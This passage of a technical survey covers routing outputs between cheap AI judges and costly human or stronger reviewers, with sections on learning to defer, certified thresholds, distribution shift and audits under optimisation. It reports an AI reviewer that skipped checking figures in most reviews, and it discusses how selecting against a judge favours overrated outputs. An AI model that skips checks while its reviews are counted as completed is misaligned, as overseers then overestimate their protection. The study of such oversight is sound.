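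Other hospitals have found no decline. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, night reports needed no more corrections than daytime reports. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 overall during the day, and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant link between shift and accuracy, even though average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next. These studies compare different staff and cases, so they can't separate the effects of tiredness, time pressure and case difficulty.

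Working faster may increase errors only modestly. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. If a reviewer in the running example normally misses 10% of bad outputs, doubling the pace would raise that to 12.5%. Reviewing everything would then cost 0.75 per output instead of 1.20, because each review would take half the time. Rushing would raise the total cost only if a miss cost more than 200 normal reviews, which is plausible for a cancer but not for most customer-service replies.

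### Deference to the machine

Reviewers can also accept a verdict they have seen too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

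| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Review can improve accuracy only on cases where the machine is wrong, and those are the cases on which the radiologists did worst. In the example with the weak judge, reviewing the outputs it passes is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 72.5% of the bad ones, so catching 82% would be enough but catching 45.5% would not. If showing reviewers the judge's verdict changed their catch rate by this much, it could determine whether the review was worthwhile.

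The researchers supplied the suggestions in this experiment, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary practice. Other experiments have found the same tendency. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly and wrong advice made them less accurate than having no advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

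In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative views of AI were more accurate overall because they let fewer wrong labels stand, but they also changed more correct labels.

A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a physician's notes came from a consultation that used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test didn't measure how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

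AI reviewers can also fail to check their inputs. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs drafted by a smaller model and could look up each figure in the company's published accounts. When the error rate was 2%, it looked up nothing in about three out of four reviews. That was nearly the right decision in this task, since checking one figure would have saved less than a minute per draft. But a team that counted these reviews as completed checks would overestimate its protection.

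### Learning to defer

If reviewers make predictable mistakes, a router can learn to avoid sending them those cases. *Learning to defer* trains a router on examples that include the input x, the correct answer y and the expert's answer m. The system has a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which is 0 if that answer stands and 1 if the expert decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the deferral loss as

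L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where E is the average over inputs and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is simply the share of wrong final answers. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, which is the condition a > m applied to each input separately.

This loss is hard to minimize directly. Developers usually train a neural network by making small changes to its weights that reduce the loss. Most small changes don't alter any decision, so the deferral loss stays flat until a decision flips, then jumps, which leaves the training method no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute and try to prove that it leads to the same decisions.

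Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as one more class. A network that chooses between "good" and "bad" gets a third output, and the three outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. If p_y is the probability of the correct answer and p_d the probability of "defer", the loss on one example is

−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_d.

The first term always trains the network to give the correct answer itself, and the second term rewards deferring only when the expert is right.

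Suppose a reply has a 70% chance of being bad and the expert has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. The probabilities that minimize the average loss are proportional to 0.7 for "bad", 0.3 for "good" and 0.9 for "defer". Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives 37%, 16% and 47%, so the network defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the probabilities would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the network would answer "bad". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss always gives the best rule, provided the network can represent any function.

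Training the classifier and the rejector together can be better than adding a router to a finished classifier. Suppose an expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to handle both groups. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both and may do badly on each. If it is trained with the rejector, it can be fitted mainly to the smaller group, while the rejector sends the larger group to the expert.

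The training data must record the expert's mistakes. If a team uses its reviewers' verdicts as the reference labels, m always equals y, and the router will be trained as if the reviewers never made mistakes. The team needs a better source of truth for at least some cases, such as later outcomes or a panel of specialists. The record can also go out of date, since the galaxy study found that reviewers' accuracy can change with the mix of cases they receive.

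### Several experts with different costs

Many systems have more than one costly action. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) adds one class for each expert. The cost of using an expert can be a fixed fee plus a penalty if the expert is wrong. In the table below, the penalty for an error is 1, and the fee is 0.01 for a stronger AI judge and 0.08 for a human. Each cell gives the chance of being right, followed by the expected cost.

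| Reply | Cheap judge | Stronger AI judge | Human | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 96%, 0.04 | 96%, 0.05 | 97%, 0.11 | Cheap judge |
| Technical | 70%, 0.30 | 95%, 0.06 | 93%, 0.15 | Stronger AI judge |
| Sarcastic | 65%, 0.35 | 75%, 0.26 | 92%, 0.16 | Human |

A router that uses only the cheap judge's confidence could flag the last two replies as needing help, but could not choose which expert to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a learned router on distorted images with three groups of human labellers, whose average accuracy was between 43% and 45%. The experts the router chose were substantially more accurate on the images they received than experts picked at random.

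The 2020 proof assumes an unlimited choice of functions, but real networks have a fixed size. Later work showed that with a limited network, minimizing the 2020 loss can fail to find an error-free system even when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give losses that avoid this problem for several experts, under some conditions. One set is for training the classifier and router together, and another is for training only the router, as when the team can't retrain the cheap judge.

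### The cost of training the router

Standard training methods require every expert to answer every training example. With three experts and 10,000 examples, the experts must give 30,000 answers before the router starts to reduce their workload.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training by asking at most one expert about each example. The method keeps a set of candidate routers that still fit the data. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer if the candidates disagree about when to use that expert. Training gives more weight to answers that were unlikely to be requested, which prevents sampling bias. In the experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual expert answers. The method still needs a reference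 label (the correct answer) for every example.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes other ways to reduce the cost, including a method that fills in missing expert answers statistically. It also proposes a router that needs no training on expert answers, which would help a team whose reviewers change often.

### Fixed capacity

When reviewers' time is limited, small differences between systems can matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review on 39.2% of its cases and the other on 29.6%. With 1,000 cases a day and capacity for 300 reviews, only the second system would meet the target.

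With several reviewers, the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. On the first, Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. Giving Ana the first case and Ben the second yields 1.55 correct answers on average, while swapping them yields 1.80. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a system called DeCCaF that makes such assignments within limits on each expert's workload and allows for some errors being worse than others.

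### Waiting in a queue

When cases arrive one at a time, each escalation can delay the others. Saketos and colleagues studied a router that receives the queue length before each decision. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finished a case in 35% of rounds.

If waiting had no cost, the router should escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. A case takes about 2.9 rounds on average to finish, so each case already in the queue adds about 0.086 to the cost of escalating another. The table shows the resulting thresholds for the last case of the day.

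| Cases already waiting | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

Earlier in the day the thresholds can only be lower, because escalating a case may also delay cases that haven't arrived yet. A router with a fixed threshold would therefore escalate too often when reviewers are busy.

The router also has to learn how reliable the cheap model is. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. When all 20 answers to a medical exam question agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Routers that treated the share of answers that agreed as the probability of being correct lost 20 to 65 times as much to bad routing decisions as the best router that learned from reviews.

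Learning is difficult because labels come only from reviews, and they arrive late when the queue is long. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, but its first three reviewed answers are all correct, which has a 22% chance of happening. A router that relied on this record would accept every later answer at that level and never get the labels that would reveal its mistake.

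To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues' router uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as evidence accumulates. In a run of 100,000 cases, three correct answers out of three would give an estimate of only about 1%, and the model would need about 39 in a row to pass the 69% threshold. This caution uses many reviews. A less cautious version had the lowest losses in all six tests, as low as a quarter of the original's. Both versions assume that experts are always right, so they would count a reviewer's mistakes as evidence about the model's accuracy.

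## Which guarantees survive a change in the inputs?

A team can use labelled cases to choose a router's threshold so that the accepted verdicts will very probably reach a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the labelled ones. Several recent methods try to keep some protection when that assumption fails, but each has to make another assumption about what has changed.

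### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a router for AI judges that compare two answers. The user picks a target rate of agreement with people, say 90%, and a tolerable chance of missing that target, say 10%.

1. People label a random sample of cases, 500 in most of the experiments.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case.
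3. Starting from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the procedure counts the cases that reach it (n) and the disagreements with people among them (k).
4. It calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements in n cases would still have a 10% chance of occurring.
5. If the bound is 10% or less, the procedure lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

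The table shows an invented example with three of the thresholds.

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 12.2% | Fail |

The router would use 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate was below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it.

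Call a threshold bad if its true disagreement rate is above 10%. The procedure tests thresholds in descending order and stops at the first failure, so it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, which keeps the overall chance of a mistake at or below 10%.

With several judges, the procedure sets a threshold for the cheapest one, then sets the next judge's threshold using only the cases the first would escalate. With three judges, it gives each threshold a third of the permitted failure probability, so the chance that any of them is bad is still at most 10%. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the case gets no verdict and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

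Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, repeating each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The router could use Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo.

| Method | Summaries: cases given a verdict | Summaries: runs reaching 90% agreement | Chatbots: cases given a verdict | Chatbots: runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
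| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full procedure with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method used the labelled data but did not allow for chance, and it missed the target about half the time. The full procedure met the target about as often as guaranteed while giving verdicts on a similar share of cases. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts on the chatbot answers.

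### Simulated annotators

The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but the router can then accept only a few cases. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's ordinary probabilities overstated how often people would agree with it. Their alternative, *simulated annotators*, shows the judge a few examples of one person's past preferences before asking about the new case. It repeats this for up to five people and averages the probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low and the router escalates.

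On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this lowered GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.642 to 0.723. Much of the improvement may not have come from simulating people, because when the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705. Real preferences made more difference on the summaries, where the AUROC was 0.731 with ordinary probabilities, 0.734 with random preferences and 0.755 with real ones.

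Every simulated person also requires another call to the judge. On Chatbot Arena, the router with five simulated people cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one simulated person, it cost 0.66 times as much, still met its target in 90.3% of runs, and gave verdicts on 60.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% with five. A team trying to save money would find the extra calls hard to justify.

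The proof does not cover any change in the inputs, but Jung and colleagues also tested the router on one. They set the thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from other chatbots. The router still met its target in more than 90% of runs, for targets from 70% to 90%. At the 85% target, it gave verdicts on 55.4% of cases. The change was mild, since the prompts came from the same site and people had judged the answers in the same way.

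### Choosing before either model runs

In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) apply a similar bound to a router that uses only the input. It chooses between a decision tree that people can inspect and a random forest of 1,500 trees, which takes more compute. The researchers run both models on labelled cases and call an input safe if the tree's error exceeds the forest's by no more than a set tolerance. They then train a small classifier, the gate, to predict from the input whether it is safe.

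The guarantee limits the share of unsafe inputs among those the gate sends to the tree. It concerns the harm from using the tree instead of the other model, so an input that both models get badly wrong counts as safe. Jung and colleagues' guarantee concerns agreement with people instead.

Uddin and colleagues also derive when such a gate can work. If a share π of all inputs is safe, and at most a share α of the inputs sent to the tree may be unsafe, then safe inputs must pass the gate more often than unsafe ones by a factor of at least

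(1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

With 66% of inputs safe and a limit of 20%, the factor is 0.34 × 0.8 / (0.66 × 0.2), or about 2.1. A gate can reach this factor on its highest-scoring inputs even if it is poor overall. In the experiments, a gate with an AUROC of only 0.57 sent 24% of inputs to the tree at this setting.

The published search for a threshold is flawed, however, because it continues after a failure. It starts with the most permissive threshold and tries stricter ones until one passes. Uddin and colleagues justify this with the same kind of argument as Jung and colleagues, but that argument requires stopping at the first failure. Continuing gives bad thresholds repeated chances to pass by luck. Ten independent tests, each with a 10% error rate, would produce at least one false pass 65% of the time. The real tests overlap heavily, so the risk is lower, but the stated proof doesn't show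 that it is at most 10%. Searching from strict to permissive and stopping at the first failure would fix the problem.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data, as long as it stays the same. Both methods assume that labelled and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that only chance determines which cases are in which set. A new kind of customer or a new product breaks this assumption.

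### Setting a threshold with 100 labels

Many teams have fewer labels than these experiments used. Li and colleagues, who tested the router that escalates from JEV to GPT-6, studied how to choose a threshold from about 100 labels. They aimed to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for every input.

For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if the router is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The average, d̄, is the measured change in accuracy. A *point rule* picks the cheapest threshold for which d̄ is at least −0.02. A *lower-bound rule* requires

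d̄ − 1.645 s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of pairs. The second term allows for the chance that the sample makes the router look better than it is.

On 100 pairs from PPE, one of the two collections in the live test, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points. That would happen if the router lost two pairs and gained none, which would make s 0.141 and the lower bound −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141/10 = −0.043. This threshold passes the point rule but fails the lower-bound rule, because the true loss could be 4.3 points. The router lost nothing at 95%, so the lower-bound rule gives a threshold of 95%.

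Li and colleagues compared the rules by repeatedly drawing small samples from 1,850 labelled pairs, choosing a threshold on each sample and testing it on the remaining pairs. With the point rule, the router lost more than two points in 40–50% of draws, however many labels it used. The lower-bound rule reduced that share to about 5% with either 96 or 192 labels.

More labels didn't help the point rule because it picks the cheapest threshold that uses up the permitted loss. The true loss therefore tends to be close to the two-point limit and exceeds it about half the time. Jung and colleagues' comparison method missed its target about half the time for the same reason.

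The lower-bound rule has its own weakness with small samples. If the router and GPT-6 are right on exactly the same pairs, s is zero and so is the bound, as though a loss were impossible. But even if the router would lose 2.9% of all pairs, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. An exact 95% bound would need 149 pairs with no losses to rule out a loss above two points. The 5% figure is therefore a result for these benchmarks and isn't proven to hold elsewhere.

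A threshold chosen on mixed data can also fail on part of it. With GPT-5.6 as the strong judge, the point rule gave a threshold of 70% based on 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. On new pairs, the router gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. In the simulation with GPT-6 and 96 labels, using the lower-bound rule to choose a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced the risk of losing more than two points to 0.6%. Li and colleagues note that the simulation understates the risk from changes in the inputs, because every sample came from the same pool.

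### How many labels a guarantee needs

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a valid procedure can provide a guarantee. In their example, 5% of a system's accepted outputs are wrong, and a team wants to certify an error rate of at most 10%, allowing a 5% chance of a false certificate. To have an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, the team needs 179 labelled outputs that the system would accept.

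Guaranteeing the rate separately for 50 groups, such as types of request, takes 450 labelled outputs per group, because the tests have to share the 5% failure probability. The number of labels needed depends much more on the gap between the true error rate and the limit than on the number of groups. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 labels. A system with an error rate just under the limit may therefore never get a certificate, and a team with few labels can't infer from a failed test that its system is bad.

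### A change in the mix and a change in the answers

Priye and colleagues then tested what happens to a guarantee when the inputs change. They used classifiers that assign a user's request to one of 150 purposes, such as checking a bank balance. They aimed for at least 90% of accepted answers to be right. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the purposes.

When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were right under the old threshold. *Reweighting* can correct for this kind of label shift without new labels, by counting some old cases more than others. Suppose out-of-scope requests made up 5% of the labelled data and now make up 30% of incoming requests. Each labelled out-of-scope request then counts 0.30/0.05 = 6 times, and each of the others 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 times. Suppose also that the classifier accepts 90% of the ordinary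 requests, gets 3% of those wrong, and wrongly accepts 30% of the out-of-scope ones. The error rate among accepted answers is then 4.7% before reweighting and 15.1% after, so the team knows it needs a stricter threshold.

| Threshold set with | Accepted answers that were right | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

With exact weights, the system met the target again but accepted fewer than half of the requests. Calculating these weights requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests. When a second classifier estimated the weights from the inputs, accuracy improved but stayed below 90%. Reweighting also assumes that the classifier performs as before within each group, so it would fail if the new out-of-scope requests were harder to recognise than the old ones.

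The researchers next kept the inputs the same but changed the correct answers, so that a fraction of the confident, correct answers became errors. This is a concept shift, like the online shop's new refund period. Every type of input is as common as before, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Fresh labels helped when 5% of those answers were changed. They gave a threshold at which 91.3% of accepted answers were right, though the system accepted only about half of the requests. With 10% changed, no threshold passed and the system accepted nothing.

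A team also has to notice the change before collecting fresh labels. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and looked for a change at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in the answers only 11.3% of the time. Telling a small rise in errors from chance takes many labels, and the router keeps accepting wrong answers in the meantime.

### Planning for a worse mix of cases

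Designers can also prepare a router for changes in the inputs before they happen. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a router that decides whether a language-model judge should answer at once or reason at length first. Its training maximizes accuracy on the worst population in a defined set, whereas ordinary training would maximize average accuracy within a budget. It also requires the cost to stay within the budget on the most expensive population in that set.

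The set contains every population Q whose *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the training data P,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/P(i)),

is below a chosen limit. Here i runs over the training examples and Q(i) is the weight that the new population gives to each. The divergence is zero when the weights haven't changed, and it grows as they move further from the originals.

In practice, RACER gives more weight to the examples on which the judge does badly. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the training examples. At one setting, each example it gets wrong counts e (about 2.72) times as much as each one it gets right. Accuracy on the reweighted data is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2.72), or about 60%, and the divergence is about 0.11. RACER searches for a router that does well on this harder mix.

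Every population in the set is a reweighted version of the training data, so if that data contained no Spanish replies, none of the populations will either. The data also doesn't show that the correct verdict on an old reply changes when the shop changes its refund policy. RACER can therefore account for a larger share of the difficult cases already in its training data, but its theory doesn't cover new kinds of input or changed answers. The user must also decide how large a change to allow for. Zhang and colleagues warn that allowing for too large a change makes the router limit cost so strictly that it uses too little reasoning.

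The theorems about RACER guarantee that its training problem has a single best solution and that the algorithm approaches it quickly, under conditions that include bounded costs and weights. They don't limit the error rate on new inputs, so evidence about that rate has to come from experiments.

In one experiment with the router RACER, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a direct answer on the training data and 4.7 times as much on the test data. A version of RACER protected only against higher costs stayed within its budget but was less accurate than versions without this protection. Another experiment tested RACER on three benchmarks absent from its training data. With three sizes of the Qwen3 model, it was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best competing router. For two of the sizes, it also cost slightly more than that router, so better routing may not explain the whole gain.

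### Separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines certified thresholds with a check for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested small open models from the Qwen and Phi families that return probabilities as JEV does, not JEV itself. The method sets a threshold for each known kind of data, using the same strict-to-permissive search as Jung and colleagues. It compares a new input with labelled examples of each kind and uses the threshold for the closest match. If no match is close enough, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on data that the researchers chose to represent a shift.

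The guarantee holds for a known kind of data if new inputs of that kind are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and instead count how often the error rate among accepted answers exceeded its 10% limit. They trained each of two Qwen models three times and tested every version on nine changed datasets, for 27 tests per model.

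| Method | Small model: tests over the limit | Small model: inputs accepted | Larger model: tests over the limit | Larger model: inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

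(The second method gives a set of plausible answers for each input and accepts when the set contains only one. It controls how often the set includes the right answer, which is a different quantity from the error rate among accepted answers.)

The benefit for the small model came mostly from SHIFT-JEV's risk score, which combines several signals such as the margin and the number of options. Checking whether inputs were familiar barely mattered, since using the ordinary threshold for every input gave the same 4 and 6 violations. Applying the stricter threshold to every input did better, but this rule was found only after the results were seen, so it needs a new test. Five of the larger model's six violations came from a single training run. One unlucky threshold can fail on many datasets at once, so the 27 tests provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would.

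With a limit of 5%, SHIFT-JEV had no violations, but only because it accepted none of the small model's answers and just 1.4% of the larger model's. Even strict thresholds would have failed on the hardest datasets. When the small model sorted customer messages into 77 types or financial news into 20, 30% to 60% of the answers in its most confident 5% were wrong.

SHIFT-JEV was much better at detecting changes in the mix of correct answers. It compared how often the model gave each answer in a window of 50 inputs with the usual frequencies, and detected 95–99% of these changes. Detectors based on confidence or on the inputs missed them. The test would not detect a change in the correct answers if the model's answers stayed the same.

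### Testing the judge in each new context

When the context changes, a team can collect a few labels instead of assuming that an old guarantee still holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) does this for average quality, such as the average score of a new chatbot version.

The team first uses a small sample with both judge scores and reference labels to learn a function f that converts a judge's score into an expected reference score. The function can also use features such as an answer's length, to correct a judge that favours long answers. In each new context, such as a new prompt, a new group of users or a later month, the team collects reference labels for another small sample and calculates the average *residual*, the reference score minus the converted score. If the average is close to zero, the team keeps using f. Otherwise it refits f on new labels or declines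 to report an average.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five versions of a chatbot, one of them instructed to be unhelpful. Converted scores were about right for the three other new versions they checked but averaged 0.31 too high for the unhelpful one, and the test detected this error. Across many experiments, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true average, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. With reference labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

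The reference scores came from GPT-5, so these results show how well a cheap judge can stand in for GPT-5, not whether it agrees with people. In Landesberg's later best-of-four study, GPT-5 was the cheap judge and captured only 21% of the possible gain in quality.

A passed test can also mean that the sample was too small. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 50 of them has a standard error of 0.028. A gap of 0.31 would be obvious, but a gap of 0.03 would usually go undetected and could still reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

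### Why a valid average doesn't justify a single verdict

The test only checks that errors cancel out across a whole context. Suppose a judge's converted score is 0.6 for each of 100 replies, and the reference score is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. The average residual is zero, so the test passes, and the estimated average of 0.6 is correct. But a shop that sent every reply with a converted score above 0.5 would send all 100, including the 50 whose reference score is only 0.3.

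Guarantees on accepted verdicts are closer to what a router needs, but they are also averages. The shop's judge could meet a 90% target overall while getting most of its Spanish verdicts wrong, if Spanish replies were rare.

The team can test each language separately if it has enough labels for each, and it can divide the replies further by product or type of complaint. Each division makes the guarantee more specific but requires more labels. The team can check the verdict on a single reply only by getting that reply's reference label, which means taking the costly action.

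## What changes when a system optimises against the cheap judge?

The guarantees on accepted verdicts assume that the judge's scores do not influence which inputs arrive. Many systems break this assumption on purpose. Some generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, while others train a model to write outputs that score well. Both methods favour outputs the judge overrates as well as good ones, so the judge's errors can be far more common among the outputs they produce than among ordinary ones.

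### Why the winning score is too high

A judge's score is the true quality plus an error. Suppose 100 replies all have a true quality of 60 points, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A reply picked at random scores 60 on average, but the highest of the 100 scores averages about 72.5, because the top-scoring reply is the one with the largest error.

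Ma and Zhao prove a limit on this effect. If each candidate's error averages zero and large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected over-prediction for the highest-scoring of N candidates is at most

2σ√(ln N).

For the 100 replies, the bound is 2 × 5 × 2.15, or about 21.5 points. It holds because the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error in the pool, whose expected size grows no faster than √(ln N), even if the errors are correlated. With 10,000 replies, the bound rises to about 30 points and the actual average over-prediction in this example rises to about 19. More candidates therefore make the winning score less trustworthy, although the effect grows slowly.

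In this example the replies are equally good, so picking an overrated one does no harm beyond the inflated score. The harm comes when the overrated candidate is worse than the others, and ordinary accuracy measures can miss this completely. One such measure is R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. In a construction by Ma and Zhao, half of the candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a value of 0. The judge scores every candidate correctly except for one worthless candidate, which gets 1.1. With 10,000 candidates,

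R² = 1 − 4 × 1.1² / 10,000 = 0.9995,

but the highest-scoring candidate is as bad as any in the pool. The opposite can also happen. If two candidates have values of 0 and 1 and the judge scores them 0 and 3, R² is −7, yet the judge picks the better one.

What matters is the order of the scores. Ma and Zhao prove that a judge's pick is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if, and only if, the judge always gives a higher score to the better of two candidates that differ by more than ε. (This is where GPT-5 fell short in the best-of-four study.)

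### Proposing and certifying

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to separate two jobs. The cheap judge may *propose* what to evaluate next, and developers may train it on anything, including its own predictions. But the system must use only true evaluations, meaning results from the costly action, to *certify* conclusions such as ruling out a candidate, ending the search or reporting a value.

The proof allows for noisy evaluations. The system puts an interval around each candidate's average result, wide enough that the chance of any interval ever missing the true value is at most, say, 5%. This limit holds however the judge chose what to evaluate, because the noise in the evaluations doesn't depend on the judge. If every interval contains its true value, a candidate whose interval lies entirely above all the others must be the best. The chance of a wrong conclusion therefore stays within 5% even if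 a bad judge wastes evaluations.

The guarantee fails if the system counts predictions as measurements. Suppose candidate A has a true value of 0 and candidate B has a true value of 10, but the judge predicts 10 for A and 0 for B. In each round, the system records both predictions as new measurements. The averages stay at 10 and 0, but the intervals shrink as the recorded measurements accumulate. Once each interval extends less than 5 points either side of its average, the system is certain to certify A, the worse candidate, even though it has made no true evaluations.

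A router can make the same mistake when it updates its estimate of the judge's accuracy. If it counts the verdicts it accepts as reference labels, it compares those verdicts with themselves, so the estimated error rate falls as it accepts more. Ma and Zhao's result doesn't rule out every use of predictions in a conclusion. Prediction-powered inference, for example, is still sound because it uses human labels to correct the judge's average.

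In one test, Ma and Zhao searched 1,152 settings for a machine-learning model, where each true evaluation required training the model. The search reached its target quality after 94 evaluations when a cheap judge proposed the settings, and after 204 when they were proposed at random. They also trained a judge only on below-average settings and trusted its pick without checking it. That judge predicted a value of 0.43 for a setting whose true value was 0.34.

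### Auditing the winners

A team that wants to use the judge's winners without evaluating every one needs an audit, but checking randomly chosen outputs can be misleading. Suppose the judge seriously overrates 1% of candidates. A pool of 100 then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. If these candidates get the highest scores, the winner will be overrated in 63% of pools.

With random checks, the team would have to show that the judge overrates at most about 1 in 10,000 candidates to establish that at most 1% of winners are overrated. That would take about 30,000 evaluations without finding an overrated candidate. Ma and Zhao propose an audit that imitates how the judge is actually used. The team draws a pool, lets the judge pick a winner, evaluates only that winner, and repeats. If none of about 300 winners is seriously overrated, the team can conclude with 95% confidence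 that the rate is at most 1%.

Ma and Zhao trained two linear models by the same method on the same task. In random checks, the models seriously over-predicted at almost the same rate, 24.7% and 25.2%. But when each model was used to select from pools of 1,000, the first never seriously over-predicted its selections, while the second always did.

Their theorems on how many evaluations an audit needs cover three guarantees. The table gives these numbers for pools of 100, with a 10% limit on failures and a 5% chance of a false certificate.

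| Guarantee | What each round evaluates | True evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's score is not far above its true value | The winner | At least 29 |
| The winner's true value is above a certified floor | The winner | 240 |
| No candidate in the pool is much better than the winner | The winner of one pool and one fresh candidate | At least 5,990 |

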